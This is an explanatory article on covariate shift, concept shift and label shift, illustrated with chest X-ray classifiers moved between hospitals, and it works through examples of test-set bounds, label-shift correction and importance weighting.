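# Covariate Shift, Concept Shift and Testing on Several Unseen Target Domains

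## Predictors, domains and what a test set can tell

Covariate shift and concept shift are two ways the data people give a predictive model can differ from its training data. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, while in concept shift that relation changes. Both cause trouble because developers usually test a model on data like its training data, and other people then use it elsewhere.

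Medical imaging is a common example. A team trains a classifier on chest X-rays from one hospital, tests it on more X-rays from that hospital, and then gives it to a second hospital with different scanners, different patients and perhaps different diagnostic habits. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) did roughly this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, training two neural networks on X-rays from the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and testing them on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

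### Inputs, labels and risk

Supervised learning means training on examples whose answers are already known. Each example pairs an input X with a label Y. X might be the pixels of one chest X-ray, and Y whether that patient has pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). A predictor is any rule h that turns an input into a guess at the label. It can be a neural network with millions of parameters or a rule that always answers "no".

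The pairs come from a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives a probability to every combination of film and diagnosis. In *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2025) states the standard assumption that the training pairs are independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution, and that new cases come from the same one. For a hospital, P(X,Y) depends on which patients come in, how the scanner alters the picture, how common edema is, and how the doctors decide that a film shows it.

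A loss function ℓ puts a price on each kind of mistake. The usual choice for classification is zero-one loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, though this is often the wrong price. Seldin's example is a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a call to the fire brigade costs 2,000. A false alarm then costs 2,000 and a missed fire 3,000,000. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss over the joint distribution:

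R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

With zero-one loss, this is simply the error rate over an endless supply of cases from the same place.

No predictor has a lower risk than the Bayes predictor. For each input x, it gives the answer with the smallest expected loss under P(Y|X = x), the distribution of labels among cases with input x. Under zero-one loss, that answer is the most probable label. The fire alarm has a different loss, so the best alarm rings whenever the probability of fire exceeds 2,000/3,002,000, about 1 in 1,500. In a house worth 10,000,000 kroner, the cut-off falls to about 1 in 5,000, so the best predictor changes even if the probability of fire stays the same. Even the Bayes predictor makes mistakes if identical-looking films come from both sick and healthy patients. Its answer for a given film depends only on P(Y|X) and the loss, not on how often such films occur.

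A domain is a source of data with its own joint distribution, here one hospital. A model is trained on a source domain and used or tested on a target domain. The support of a domain is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability, and two domains can have different supports. The Hanoi collection in the study by Chapagai and colleagues contains only films for which the beam passed from back to front. In 38% of the NIH test films the beam went the other way, which is usual when a patient cannot stand. A team that trained only on the Hanoi films would have no examples from this second region and could not determine the right answers there from the Hanoi data.

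### What a held-out test set guarantees

Developers can't compute R(h) directly because they don't know P(X,Y). They can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the examples they have. On the training examples, the empirical risk tends to be too low, sometimes far too low. Seldin describes a rule that copies the label of the most similar training example. This rule makes no mistakes on the training set because each training example is most similar to itself. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and use them as a test set.

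If they also choose the predictor without looking at the test set, each test example gives an independent draw of the loss, with mean R(h). Averaging n of these is like estimating a coin's bias from n tosses. For losses between 0 and 1, Seldin derives the guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(h) − R̂(h)| < √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

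where R̂(h) is the average loss on the test set. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) the margin is 0.136 for 100 test examples, 0.043 for 1,000 and 0.014 for 10,000. It shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The size of the model does not appear in the formula, and neither does the shape of P(X,Y). The bound holds for a huge network on images just as it does for a one-line rule on a spreadsheet, which is a large part of why test sets became the standard way to judge models.

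The estimate depends on three conditions, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists: the test data must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. The first is easier to break than people expect. Suppose a team tests a nearest-neighbour rule, dislikes the score, tries a neural network on the same test set and keeps it because it scores better. Seldin explains that the network's score is then a biased estimate of its risk, because the team used the test set to choose. If a team picks the best of M candidates this way, the one-sided margin becomes √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ). With 1,000 test examples and 95% confidence, that is 0.039 for a single candidate and 0.070 for a thousand. The margin grows slowly, but many research groups test candidates on the same public datasets, and Seldin considers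 many popular datasets heavily overfitted.

Dependence between test examples can be harder to notice. The NIH test set used by Chapagai and colleagues has 21,834 films from only 6,161 patients, and films of the same patient are not independent. Chapagai and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole patients rather than individual films, which accounts for this dependence.

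### Where the guarantee stops

A predictor has risk R_S on the source distribution and R_T on the target distribution. A test set from the source estimates R_S, and a larger one estimates it better. With infinitely many source examples, the developers would know R_S exactly but would still have no guarantee about R_T.

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which the target has the same pictures of cats and dogs as the source but every label is swapped. A classifier with 95% accuracy on the source then has 5% accuracy on the target. Nothing rules this out without some assumption about how the two domains relate.

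Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) explain in *Accuracy on the Line* that a model's accuracies on two distributions can differ by no more than the distance between the distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, such as "the model answers correctly". But real hospitals can be about as far apart as this measure allows. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify the hospital system from the film alone. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test films and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital. The event "the network answers NIH" therefore has a probability near 1 in one domain and near 0 in the other. The distance is then roughly 0.999 or more, so the bound permits almost any fall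 in accuracy.

Models with similar source accuracy sometimes differ widely in target accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained many classifiers to detect tumours on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Among the models with 95% accuracy on the source, accuracy at a hospital absent from training ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. For many other pairs of datasets, they found a tight linear relation between source and target accuracy (after rescaling both), so models can be ranked well for those targets by their source accuracy. But they established this by testing on the targets, and someone with only the source test set would not know whether the relation held.

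Results for chest films are mixed. Chapagai and colleagues scored their networks by AUROC, the probability that a film with a given finding scores higher than a film without it, averaged over findings. For their convolutional network, it fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The two NIH figures differ because each outside site shares a different set of findings with the NIH. Cleaner labels may explain the rise, since radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while the NIH labels came from automatic reading of written reports. The cut-offs for calling a finding present transferred much less well than the rankings. With the cut-off tuned on NIH data, the network caught 42% of edema cases at the NIH and 0.8% (1 case in 121) at Stanford.

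Zech and colleagues came closer to showing why a good score on data from the training hospitals can mislead. Their pneumonia detector, trained on pooled films from the NIH and Mount Sinai, reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from the same pool and 0.815 at a third hospital system, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai films and about 1% of the NIH ones, and ranking patients by hospital alone reached 0.861 on the pooled test set. The detector's pooled score was valid for new films from that pool, where recognising the hospital helps predict pneumonia, but this doesn't help within Indiana. When Zech and colleagues rebuilt the training pool with equal prevalence at both hospitals, they no longer detected a drop in Indiana. When they made prevalence differ tenfold, the pooled score rose, but the gain did not extend to Indiana. The experiment isolates one cause of the gap,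 though the gap's exact size is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases.

Falls of this sort seem to be common, though often smaller. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reports a median fall in AUROC of about 0.03 at outside sites. One model's specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70%. Only six studies met the paper's criteria, and specificity rose in two of them, so these results are a rough guide at best. The paper also cites an earlier review of 86 algorithms, 81% of which did worse on outside data.

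### Two ways to split a joint distribution

To say that a target "differs" from the source does not get anyone very far, because a joint distribution can change in many ways. It helps to split it into factors, and there are two ways to do so:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the first factorization, P(X)P(Y|X), P(X) is the mix of films a hospital produces, and P(Y|X) is the chance of each diagnosis given the film. In the second, P(Y)P(X|Y), P(Y) is how common each diagnosis is, and P(X|Y) describes what its films look like. Researchers name the kinds of shift by which factor changes. In covariate shift only P(X) changes, in concept shift P(Y|X) changes, and in label shift P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed.

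The choice of factorization affects what seems to have changed. For example, a shadow might appear on 80% of films with pneumonia and 10% of films without it, at every hospital. Where 1% of patients have pneumonia, a film with the shadow has about a 7% chance of being a pneumonia case. Where 34% have it, the chance is about 80%. Only P(Y) differs between these hospitals if the joint distribution is factored as P(Y)P(X|Y), but both factors differ if it is factored as P(X)P(Y|X). Under zero-one loss, the Bayes predictor's prediction for the same film changes from no to yes.

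Splitting the distribution into P(Y) and P(X|Y) can rule out some explanations. Edema was far more common in the Stanford test films than in the NIH ones, 17% against 2%. But sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model catches at a fixed threshold, depends only on P(X|Y). The change in prevalence therefore cannot explain the fall in sensitivity from 42% to under 1%, and P(X|Y) must have changed as well. The cause may be the films themselves, since 84% of the Stanford films with a recorded view had the front-to-back beam, against 38% at the NIH. Or it may be the labels, since a panel of radiologists decided what counted as edema at Stanford. We cannot tell which from the scores alone. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) describes an attempt to separate such explanations for breast-tissue slides at an outside hospital, with distinct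 checks for changes in the inputs, prevalence and mix of cases.

The n in the test-set bound is the number of films, and adding films from one hospital does not increase the number of hospitals sampled. The 3,000 films from Hanoi are enough to estimate average risk fairly well across the two hospitals that supplied them, but two hospitals in one city are a very small sample of hospitals. Had Chapagai and colleagues tested only there, they would have seen their networks' AUROC improve outside the training domain, and had they tested only at Stanford, they would have seen it decline. This matters less to developers who know their target and can adapt to it (domain adaptation) than to those who must prepare for targets from which they have no data (domain generalization). When a model moves to a new domain, people therefore need to know which part of the joint distribution changed, and on how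 many new domains they must test the same trained model before they can infer much about its performance on the next.

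## The standard kinds of distribution shift

The two factorizations have four factors between them, and there is a kind of shift for each.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | A smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the cancer risk at a given level of smoking |
| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) | P(X), in strict definitions only | Doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, so the same film gets a different diagnosis |
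| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | An outbreak makes a disease more common, but its symptoms stay the same |
| Conditional shift (for some authors) | P(X\|Y) | P(Y), in strict definitions only | A new scanner changes how the same disease looks on film |

Authors disagree about several of these names, and a single change in the world can fit more than one row.

### Where the names come from

Storkey (2009), in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, sorted shifts by how the data came about. He listed six kinds. Two of them are simple covariate shift and prior probability shift, an older name for label shift. The other four describe how a mismatch arises:

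- Sample selection bias occurs when a filter that depends on the label decides which examples reach the training set. For instance, people who collect handwriting may throw out illegible characters, and some characters are harder to write clearly than others.
- Imbalanced data is a label shift that developers cause on purpose, by discarding examples of a common class to save computation.
- Domain shift is a change in measurement, as when a camera moves from a bright place to a dark one.
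- Source component shift occurs when the data come from several sources and their proportions change, for example when a shop starts buying more of a product from one factory and less from another. Storkey thought this might be the most common kind.

The list does not include concept shift, which Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues added in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012). Their survey also tried to standardize the other terms, which had been used inconsistently. Shimodaira had introduced "covariate shift" in 2000 for a change in P(X), but one of the later papers the survey quotes used it for a change in P(Y|X), roughly the opposite. The survey itself defines label shift inconsistently, with P(X|Y) fixed in the formal definition but P(Y|X) fixed in the closing summary.

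The survey's formal definitions depend on the direction of causation. In an X→Y problem the inputs determine the label. The survey's example is credit card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In a Y→X problem the label produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only in X→Y problems and label shift only in Y→X problems. They define concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed in X→Y problems, and as a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed in Y→X problems. They gave no name to cases where both distributions change, which they considered rarer and, at the time, "impossible to solve". But such cases may not be rare, since both P(Y) and P(X|Y) differed between the NIH and Stanford chest films.

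Usage has not settled since then, so the only safe way to tell which shift a paper means is to look for the formula. Akrout, Feriani and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications*, count any change in P(Y|X) as concept shift, whatever happens to P(X). They use "conditional shift" for a change in P(X|Y), though other authors use it for a change in P(Y|X). A new scanner therefore causes what Akrout and colleagues call conditional shift and Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift. The meaning of "domain shift" has also changed since Storkey, and Akrout and colleagues use it for any difference between source and target. Label shift probably has the most names. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, list seven alternatives to "prior probability shift", among them "target shift", "class-prior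 change" and "global drift". They also note that some authors distinguish concept shift from concept drift, while many treat "shift" and "drift" as synonyms.

The looser definition of concept shift, any change in P(Y|X), seems more useful to someone who already has a trained predictor, because such a change can make its predictions wrong whether or not P(X) has also changed. But this definition overlaps with label shift.

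### When a disease becomes more common

Suppose a medical test has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.9, so it catches 90% of sick people and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. The input X is the test result and the label Y is whether the person has the disease. A clinic where 10% of patients are sick is the source, and one where 50% are sick is the target. Out of 1,000 patients at each clinic, the expected counts are:

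| | 10% sick | 50% sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive result | 90 | 450 |
| Sick, negative result | 10 | 50 |
| Healthy, positive result | 90 | 50 |
| Healthy, negative result | 810 | 450 |

The test works equally well at both clinics, so P(X|Y) is the same and P(Y) differs, which is label shift. But the chance that someone with a positive result is sick is 0.5 at the first clinic (90 of 180 people) and 0.9 at the second (450 of 500). After a negative result, the chance is about 0.01 at the first clinic and 0.1 at the second. P(Y|X) differs for both results, so this is also concept shift in the loose sense.

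This isn't concept shift in the strict sense, because P(X) also differs between the clinics, with 18% of results positive at the first and 50% at the second. Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call it only label shift, since the disease causes the test result. The name doesn't affect what the second clinic should tell a patient with a positive result.

### Correcting label shift without target labels

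The second clinic can work out the right probabilities without finding out who is sick. It first estimates the new prevalence, π, from the share of positive results, q. Positive results come from 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so

q = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), which gives π = (q − 0.1) / 0.8

With q = 0.5, π is 0.5. The clinic then multiplies each old probability by the ratio of new to old class frequency and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

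P_T(y|x) ∝ P_S(y|x) · P_T(y) / P_S(y)

The ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the sick and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the healthy, so the odds of disease go up ninefold. After a positive result, the odds therefore change from 1:1 to 9:1, which gives the correct probability of 0.9.

The first step is necessary because the raw count of positives is a poor estimate of prevalence. At the first clinic it gives 18% when the truth is 10%, because there are 90 false positives and only 10 false negatives. At 50% prevalence the two kinds of error cancel for this test, and at 90% the raw count would be too low, at 82%. González and colleagues describe this bias in "classify and count", a method that runs a classifier on the target inputs and reports how often it predicts each class.

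The equation for π has a single solution only because sick and healthy people get positive results at different rates. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.5, half of all results would be positive at any prevalence, so the count of positives would not reveal the prevalence. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the general condition for finite sets of labels and inputs. If P(X|Y) is written as a matrix, with one distribution of inputs for each label, the new P(X) determines the new P(Y) uniquely if and only if the matrix has full rank, meaning that no label's distribution of inputs is a weighted combination of the others'. This requires at least as many distinct inputs as labels, so a test with two possible results could not determine the prevalence of three diseases.

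A test can meet this condition and still give a poor estimate. The formula for π divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 target patients, half of them positive, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 2 percentage points for the test above. For a test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, it is about 8 points, even if the clinic knows both values exactly.

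Saerens and colleagues published an iterative method in 2002 for classifiers that output probabilities. It starts from the old prevalence, computes each target patient's probability of disease, takes the average as its new estimate of the prevalence, and repeats. In the example, the estimate goes from 10% to 25.6%, 39.6%, 46.2% and 48.6%, and approaches 50%. This is an EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm, a standard type of method for estimating quantities that aren't observed directly. Storkey describes a Bayesian version, which starts from a probability distribution over possible class frequencies and updates it on the target inputs. For example, if most incoming emails contain typical spam words, a spam rate of 70% becomes far more plausible than a rate of zero.

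### Three explanations for the same test results

All of these corrections assume that P(X|Y) has stayed the same. The second clinic can't check this by counting positives, because other changes could have produced the same 50%.

For example, the second clinic might take its patients from the first, choosing them by test result so that half are positive. Selecting patients by X doesn't change P(Y|X), so this is covariate shift. Or the second clinic might have the original 10% prevalence but a bad batch of test kits, with which 90% of sick patients still test positive but so do about 46% of healthy ones. In that case P(X|Y) has changed.

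| What happened | What stayed the same | Share sick at the second clinic | Chance of disease after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease became more common (label shift) | P(X\|Y) | 50% | 0.90 |
| Doctors chose patients by test result (covariate shift) | P(Y\|X) | 25.6% | 0.50 |
| The test kits were faulty (change in P(X\|Y)) | P(Y) | 10% | 0.18 |

In each case, half of the clinic's results are positive. If the clinic applies the label-shift correction when the kits are at fault, it will tell patients that their chance of disease is 90% when it is 18%. Under label shift, the change in the inputs depends only on the new prevalence, so the clinic can estimate the prevalence from the inputs alone. Under covariate shift, the probabilities need no correction, though training a model for the new inputs may still call for importance weighting, which gives more weight to source examples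 that resemble the target. If P(X|Y) or P(Y|X) can change without restriction, there are too many unknowns to estimate from the inputs alone, and the clinic needs labels or some further assumption.

The share of sick people also rises in the covariate-shift case, from 10% to 25.6%, although P(Y|X) is unchanged. Covariate shift usually changes P(Y) because P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over the inputs, so it changes when the inputs shift towards cases with a higher or lower chance of the label. It stays the same only if the gains and losses cancel, for instance if patients move between groups with the same risk. P(X|Y) changes as well. Among the selected patients, the test has an apparent sensitivity of about 0.98 and a specificity of about 0.66, even though the kits are the same. A rise in the share of sick patients is therefore not enough to show label shift, nor is a change in sensitivity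 enough to show that a test has got worse. González and colleagues treat covariate shift with changing class frequencies as a separate variant, because methods for estimating those frequencies had mostly been tested under pure label shift. None of the existing methods in their experiments was robust to every kind of shift they simulated.

Covariate shift and label shift can both hold if the input fully determines the label. If the test never made mistakes, a positive result would mean disease at any prevalence, so an outbreak would change P(Y) and P(X) but leave P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) unchanged. The same is largely true of clear photographs of cats and dogs, since a higher share of cats doesn't make any particular picture more likely to show a cat. Even then, covariate shift can hold without label shift. If Siamese cats also make up a larger share of the cats in the new pictures, covariate shift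 still holds, but label shift doesn't because P(X|Y) has changed.

With an imperfect test, the two assumptions cannot both hold if the distribution shifts. A shift multiplies the probability of each combination of test result and disease status by some factor. If P(Y|X) stays the same, this factor depends only on the test result, and if P(X|Y) stays the same, it depends only on disease status. When all four combinations occur, both assumptions can hold only if the factor is the same for every combination. The factor must then be 1, so there is no shift.

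### Using cause and effect to choose an assumption

Since target inputs can fit several explanations, people need some other reason to prefer one. To find one, Schölkopf and colleagues look at whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. They call the first case causal prediction and the second anticausal prediction. Their main assumption is that the mechanism that turns causes into effects carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to think the other has changed.

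In one example of causal prediction, a model predicts how cells will splice a genetic sequence, that is, which pieces they will cut out and which they will join. Sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery may well have stayed the same through evolution. If so, P(X) changes from species to species and P(Y|X) does not, which is covariate shift. Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. If people start writing more 7s, P(Y) changes and there is no reason for P(X|Y) to change, which is label shift.

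The same assumption also matters when there is no shift. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that extra unlabelled inputs can't improve an estimate of P(Y|X) in causal prediction, because P(X) contains no information about it. Unlabelled inputs might help in anticausal prediction, because both P(X) and P(Y|X) depend on how the labels produce the inputs.

Akrout and colleagues go further and infer causal direction from the factorization itself, taking P(Y)P(X|Y) to mean that the label causes the input. This seems to be a mistake, because any joint distribution can be factored both ways, so the direction has to come from knowledge of how the data arose.

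The causal argument gives only a default, even when the causal direction is right. It fails for the clinic that chose its patients by test result. The disease causes the result there too, so we would expect P(X|Y) to be stable, but P(X|Y) changed and P(Y|X) stayed the same. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge this exception and credit Storkey with describing how selecting examples by the effect, or by something further downstream, changes both the distribution of causes and the apparent mechanism. They also assume that cause and effect have no hidden common cause, and Storkey explicitly sets such causes aside in his smoking example.

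The default fails for the chest films. Edema affects how a film looks, so the causal argument suggests that P(X|Y) is the same at the NIH and at Stanford, but the network's loss of sensitivity at Stanford rules that out. The causal direction is also not entirely clear. Fluid in the lungs causes the shadow on the film, but a panel of radiologists chose the label in the Stanford dataset after looking at the film, so for that label causation runs at least partly from X to Y.

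A related idea is to give a model only the inputs that cause the outcome. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) applies this idea to intensive care patients with a model called cDEEP. A theorem in the paper shows that cDEEP has the best worst-case performance if shifts come from interventions that leave the direct effects of those causes unchanged. But when the paper compared cDEEP with other methods designed to generalize, a version that used all the inputs did better than the causal one, which the paper suggests may be because the other inputs hold information that the causal ones don't fully capture. The theorem could still be right, since it concerns the worst case and the shifts in the comparison may have been milder. But the result is some evidence that discarding non-causal inputs reduces accuracy in practice.

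### When inputs and labels shift together

A clinic could face an outbreak and a new referral policy in the same month. Researchers have proposed several assumptions that allow such mixtures of shifts but still usefully restrict them. One is sparse joint shift, proposed by Chen and colleagues in 2022. It allows the label and a small number of inputs to change together in any way, as long as the remaining inputs have the same distribution once the label and those few inputs are known. If every input could change freely, the assumption would rule nothing out. For example, a second hospital might have older patients, more pneumonia and a different link between age and pneumonia. The shift is sparse if films of 70-year-olds with pneumonia have the same distribution at both hospitals, and the same holds for every other combination of age and diagnosis. Label shift is the special case in which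 only the label can change freely, and all the inputs have the same distribution once the label is known.

Factorizable joint shift restricts the mixture differently. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, analyses this kind of shift, which He and colleagues had proposed earlier. The target distribution must equal the source distribution multiplied by one factor that depends only on the input and another that depends only on the label:

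P_T(x,y) = P_S(x,y) · a(x) · b(y)

Factorizable joint shift reduces to covariate shift if b(y) is 1 everywhere, and to label shift if a(x) is 1 everywhere. Dong and colleagues observed that every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. Tasche proves this for labels of any type, including numerical ones such as length of hospital stay, whereas most earlier work covered only categorical labels.

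When a test has two results and a disease is either present or absent, a factorizable joint shift cannot change the ratio of the odds of disease after a positive result to the odds after a negative one. In the medical test example, this ratio starts at 81. Suppose an outbreak changes the expected counts to those of the second clinic, where 450 sick and 50 healthy people test positive, and 50 sick and 450 healthy people test negative. A specialist centre then accepts everyone with a positive result and half of those with a negative one, leaving 450, 50, 25 and 225. Sensitivity, specificity, prevalence and the chance of disease after a positive result all differ from their original values of 0.9, 0.9, 10% and 0.5, but the ratio is still 81. The faulty kits reduce it to about 11, so the shift they cause is not factorizable.

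Even under this restriction, the inputs alone are not enough to correct for the shift. Suppose the clinic knows only that half of the results are positive and that the ratio is still 81. Label shift with 50% sick fits these facts, and covariate shift with 25.6% sick fits them too. A mixture in which 77% are sick and 99% of those who test positive are sick also fits, as does every prevalence strictly between 0% and 100%. Tasche notes that, in general, the target inputs do not uniquely determine a factorizable joint shift without a further constraint.

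Tasche studies the constraint that a(x) must average 1 among the source examples with each label, which makes b(y) exactly the ratio of new to old label frequency. For the medical test, this allows only pure label shift. With more than two possible inputs, it can also allow a genuine mixture. Under this constraint, Tasche extends the EM method of Saerens and colleagues to numerical labels and shows that, under mild conditions, each estimate fits the target inputs at least as well as the one before. He does not show that the estimates always converge, and for some target inputs no shift that satisfies the constraint fits exactly. The analysis also requires the source to give positive probability to everything that can occur in the target, which Tasche calls a rather strong assumption.

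## Covariate shift and how it is corrected

Covariate shift causes errors even though the right answer to any given input stays the same. The standard correction, importance weighting, depends on conditions that many real targets don't meet.

### Why the best predictor stays the same

The Bayes predictor depends only on P(Y|X) and the loss, so under covariate shift the best predictor for the source is also best for the target, provided the target's support lies inside the source's. If some target inputs never occur in the source, a predictor can be perfect on the source and still give arbitrary answers for those inputs.

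Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof for models that output probabilities. Suppose some parameter setting θ* gives exactly the true P(Y|X), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. At any input x, the expected loss of another setting θ exceeds that of θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their two label distributions, a measure of difference that is never negative. The expected loss of θ* is therefore no higher than that of θ at every input, and so also on average under any distribution of inputs. Tian also shows that when a linear regression with the right model is trained only on n source examples, its target error exceeds the unavoidable noise by an amount that shrinks like 1/n.

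Even the best predictor can make more mistakes on the target than on the source. At the new clinic, which chose its patients by test result, half the patients have a positive result and half of those are sick. Any prediction for a patient with a positive result is therefore wrong half the time, and the lowest possible error rate rises from 10% at the old clinic to 25.6% at the new one. Retraining can reduce only a predictor's regret, which is its risk on a domain minus the lowest risk attainable there.

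### Why it still does harm

Models used in practice are rarely Bayes predictors, and some are too simple to become one. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a straight line fitted to data from a higher-order polynomial. The line can't match the polynomial everywhere, and the distribution of training inputs determines where it fits poorly.

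For example, suppose that y = x² exactly and that x can only be 0, 1 or 2. In the source these values have probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and in the target 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. The line with the lowest mean squared error on the source is y = 1.63x − 0.21. It predicts 3.05 at x = 2, where the true value is 4, but x = 2 is rare in the source, so the mean squared error on the source is only 0.189. On the target it is 0.488. A quadratic model can fit y = x² exactly, so it has zero error on both domains.

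A flexible model can also perform poorly if it sees few source examples where the target has many. Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, tested standard classifiers on artificial data with 20,000 training points. The labels followed a fixed formula, so P(Y|X) could not change. Bayram and Ahmed drew the target inputs from a normal distribution that they moved, stretched or rotated. With two input variables, random forests (averages of many decision trees) were the most robust, and their performance fell by between 0.1% and 2.08%. With four, performance fell by more than 25% in most cases and depended mainly on how complicated the formula was. The classifiers were also strongly biased towards the regions where training points were dense.

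The small losses in two dimensions are probably partly due to the choice of shift. In one test, the boundary between the classes bends where the first input is negative and is straight where it is positive. The shift moved the average of that input from 0 to 3, so nearly all the target points fell near the straight part, and the training data had already covered the start of it. A boundary that bent again at larger values of the first input would have been a harder test.

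### Importance weighting

If the source has too few inputs of some kind, developers can make each one count for more. The justification takes one line, which Wong (2022), in *Distribution shift*, writes as an integral. For inputs and labels that take separate values, it is

R_T(h) = Σ P_T(x) P(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y) = Σ P_S(x) P(y|x) · [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] · ℓ(h(x), y) = E_S[w(X) ℓ(h(X), Y)]

where w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x). The risk on the target equals a weighted average of losses on the source, with each example weighted by how much likelier its input is in the target. Developers who minimize the weighted average on their source examples are therefore minimizing an unbiased estimate of the target risk, without a single target label.

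*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that this ratio is the best weight in the limit of many examples if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true relation. If the model can represent the true relation, unweighted training is optimal in that limit.

The weights for the three-point example are 0.10/0.45 = 2/9, 0.45/0.45 = 1 and 0.45/0.10 = 4.5:

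| x | True y | Source probability | Target probability | Weight | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 3.05 | 3.79 |

The weighted line is y = 2.37x − 0.95, the same line that fitting to labelled target data would have given. Its error on the target falls from 0.488 to 0.189, but its error on the source rises to 0.488. Weighting doesn't change the quadratic, because a model with zero error at every point has zero weighted error under any weights.

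Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because a few examples now carry much of the total. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

A weighted average of n independent losses with equal variance has the same variance as an unweighted average of n_eff of them. In the example, the weights average 1 over the source and their squares average 2.50, so n_eff is n/2.50, or about 400 for 1,000 source examples.

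Developers can weaken the correction to get a larger effective sample, for instance by raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. In the example, using the square roots of the weights raises the effective sample size to 76%, and the line's error on the target is 0.252. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on the number of labels and how noisy they are, and it is clearly a bad one with a thousand noiseless examples.

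### What the weights require

The derivation assumes that P(y|x) is the same in both domains. If it has changed, the weights don't correct for the change and can increase the target error. Suppose that y at x = 2 is 0 in the target instead of 4. The weights are still 2/9, 1 and 4.5, because they depend only on the inputs, so they pull the line closer to the old value of 4. The target error is then 6.63 with the weights and 4.28 without them. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, make the same point about a more realistic case, in which a hidden factor affects both inputs and outcomes and its distribution differs between domains. The best linear model then also differs between domains, and Shimodaira's weights don't fix this.

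The weights also need overlap, meaning that P_S(x) must be positive wherever P_T(x) is. In practice, the correction becomes unreliable well before the overlap disappears. In the next table, the target is unchanged while x = 2 becomes rarer in the source, with the rest of the source split evenly between x = 0 and x = 1.

| Source probability of x = 2 | Weight at x = 2 | Expected examples at x = 2, out of 1,000 | Effective sample size, out of 1,000 |
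|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.5 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 45 | 10 | 48 |
| 0.001 | 450 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

In the third row the supports still overlap, so the weighted average remains unbiased. But 37% of samples of that size contain no example at x = 2. The best line through such a sample is y = x, which fits it perfectly whatever the weights. Its error on the target is 1.8, nearly four times that of the unweighted line in the original example. A quadratic model doesn't help, because y = x, y = x² and infinitely many other curves all pass through the two remaining points.

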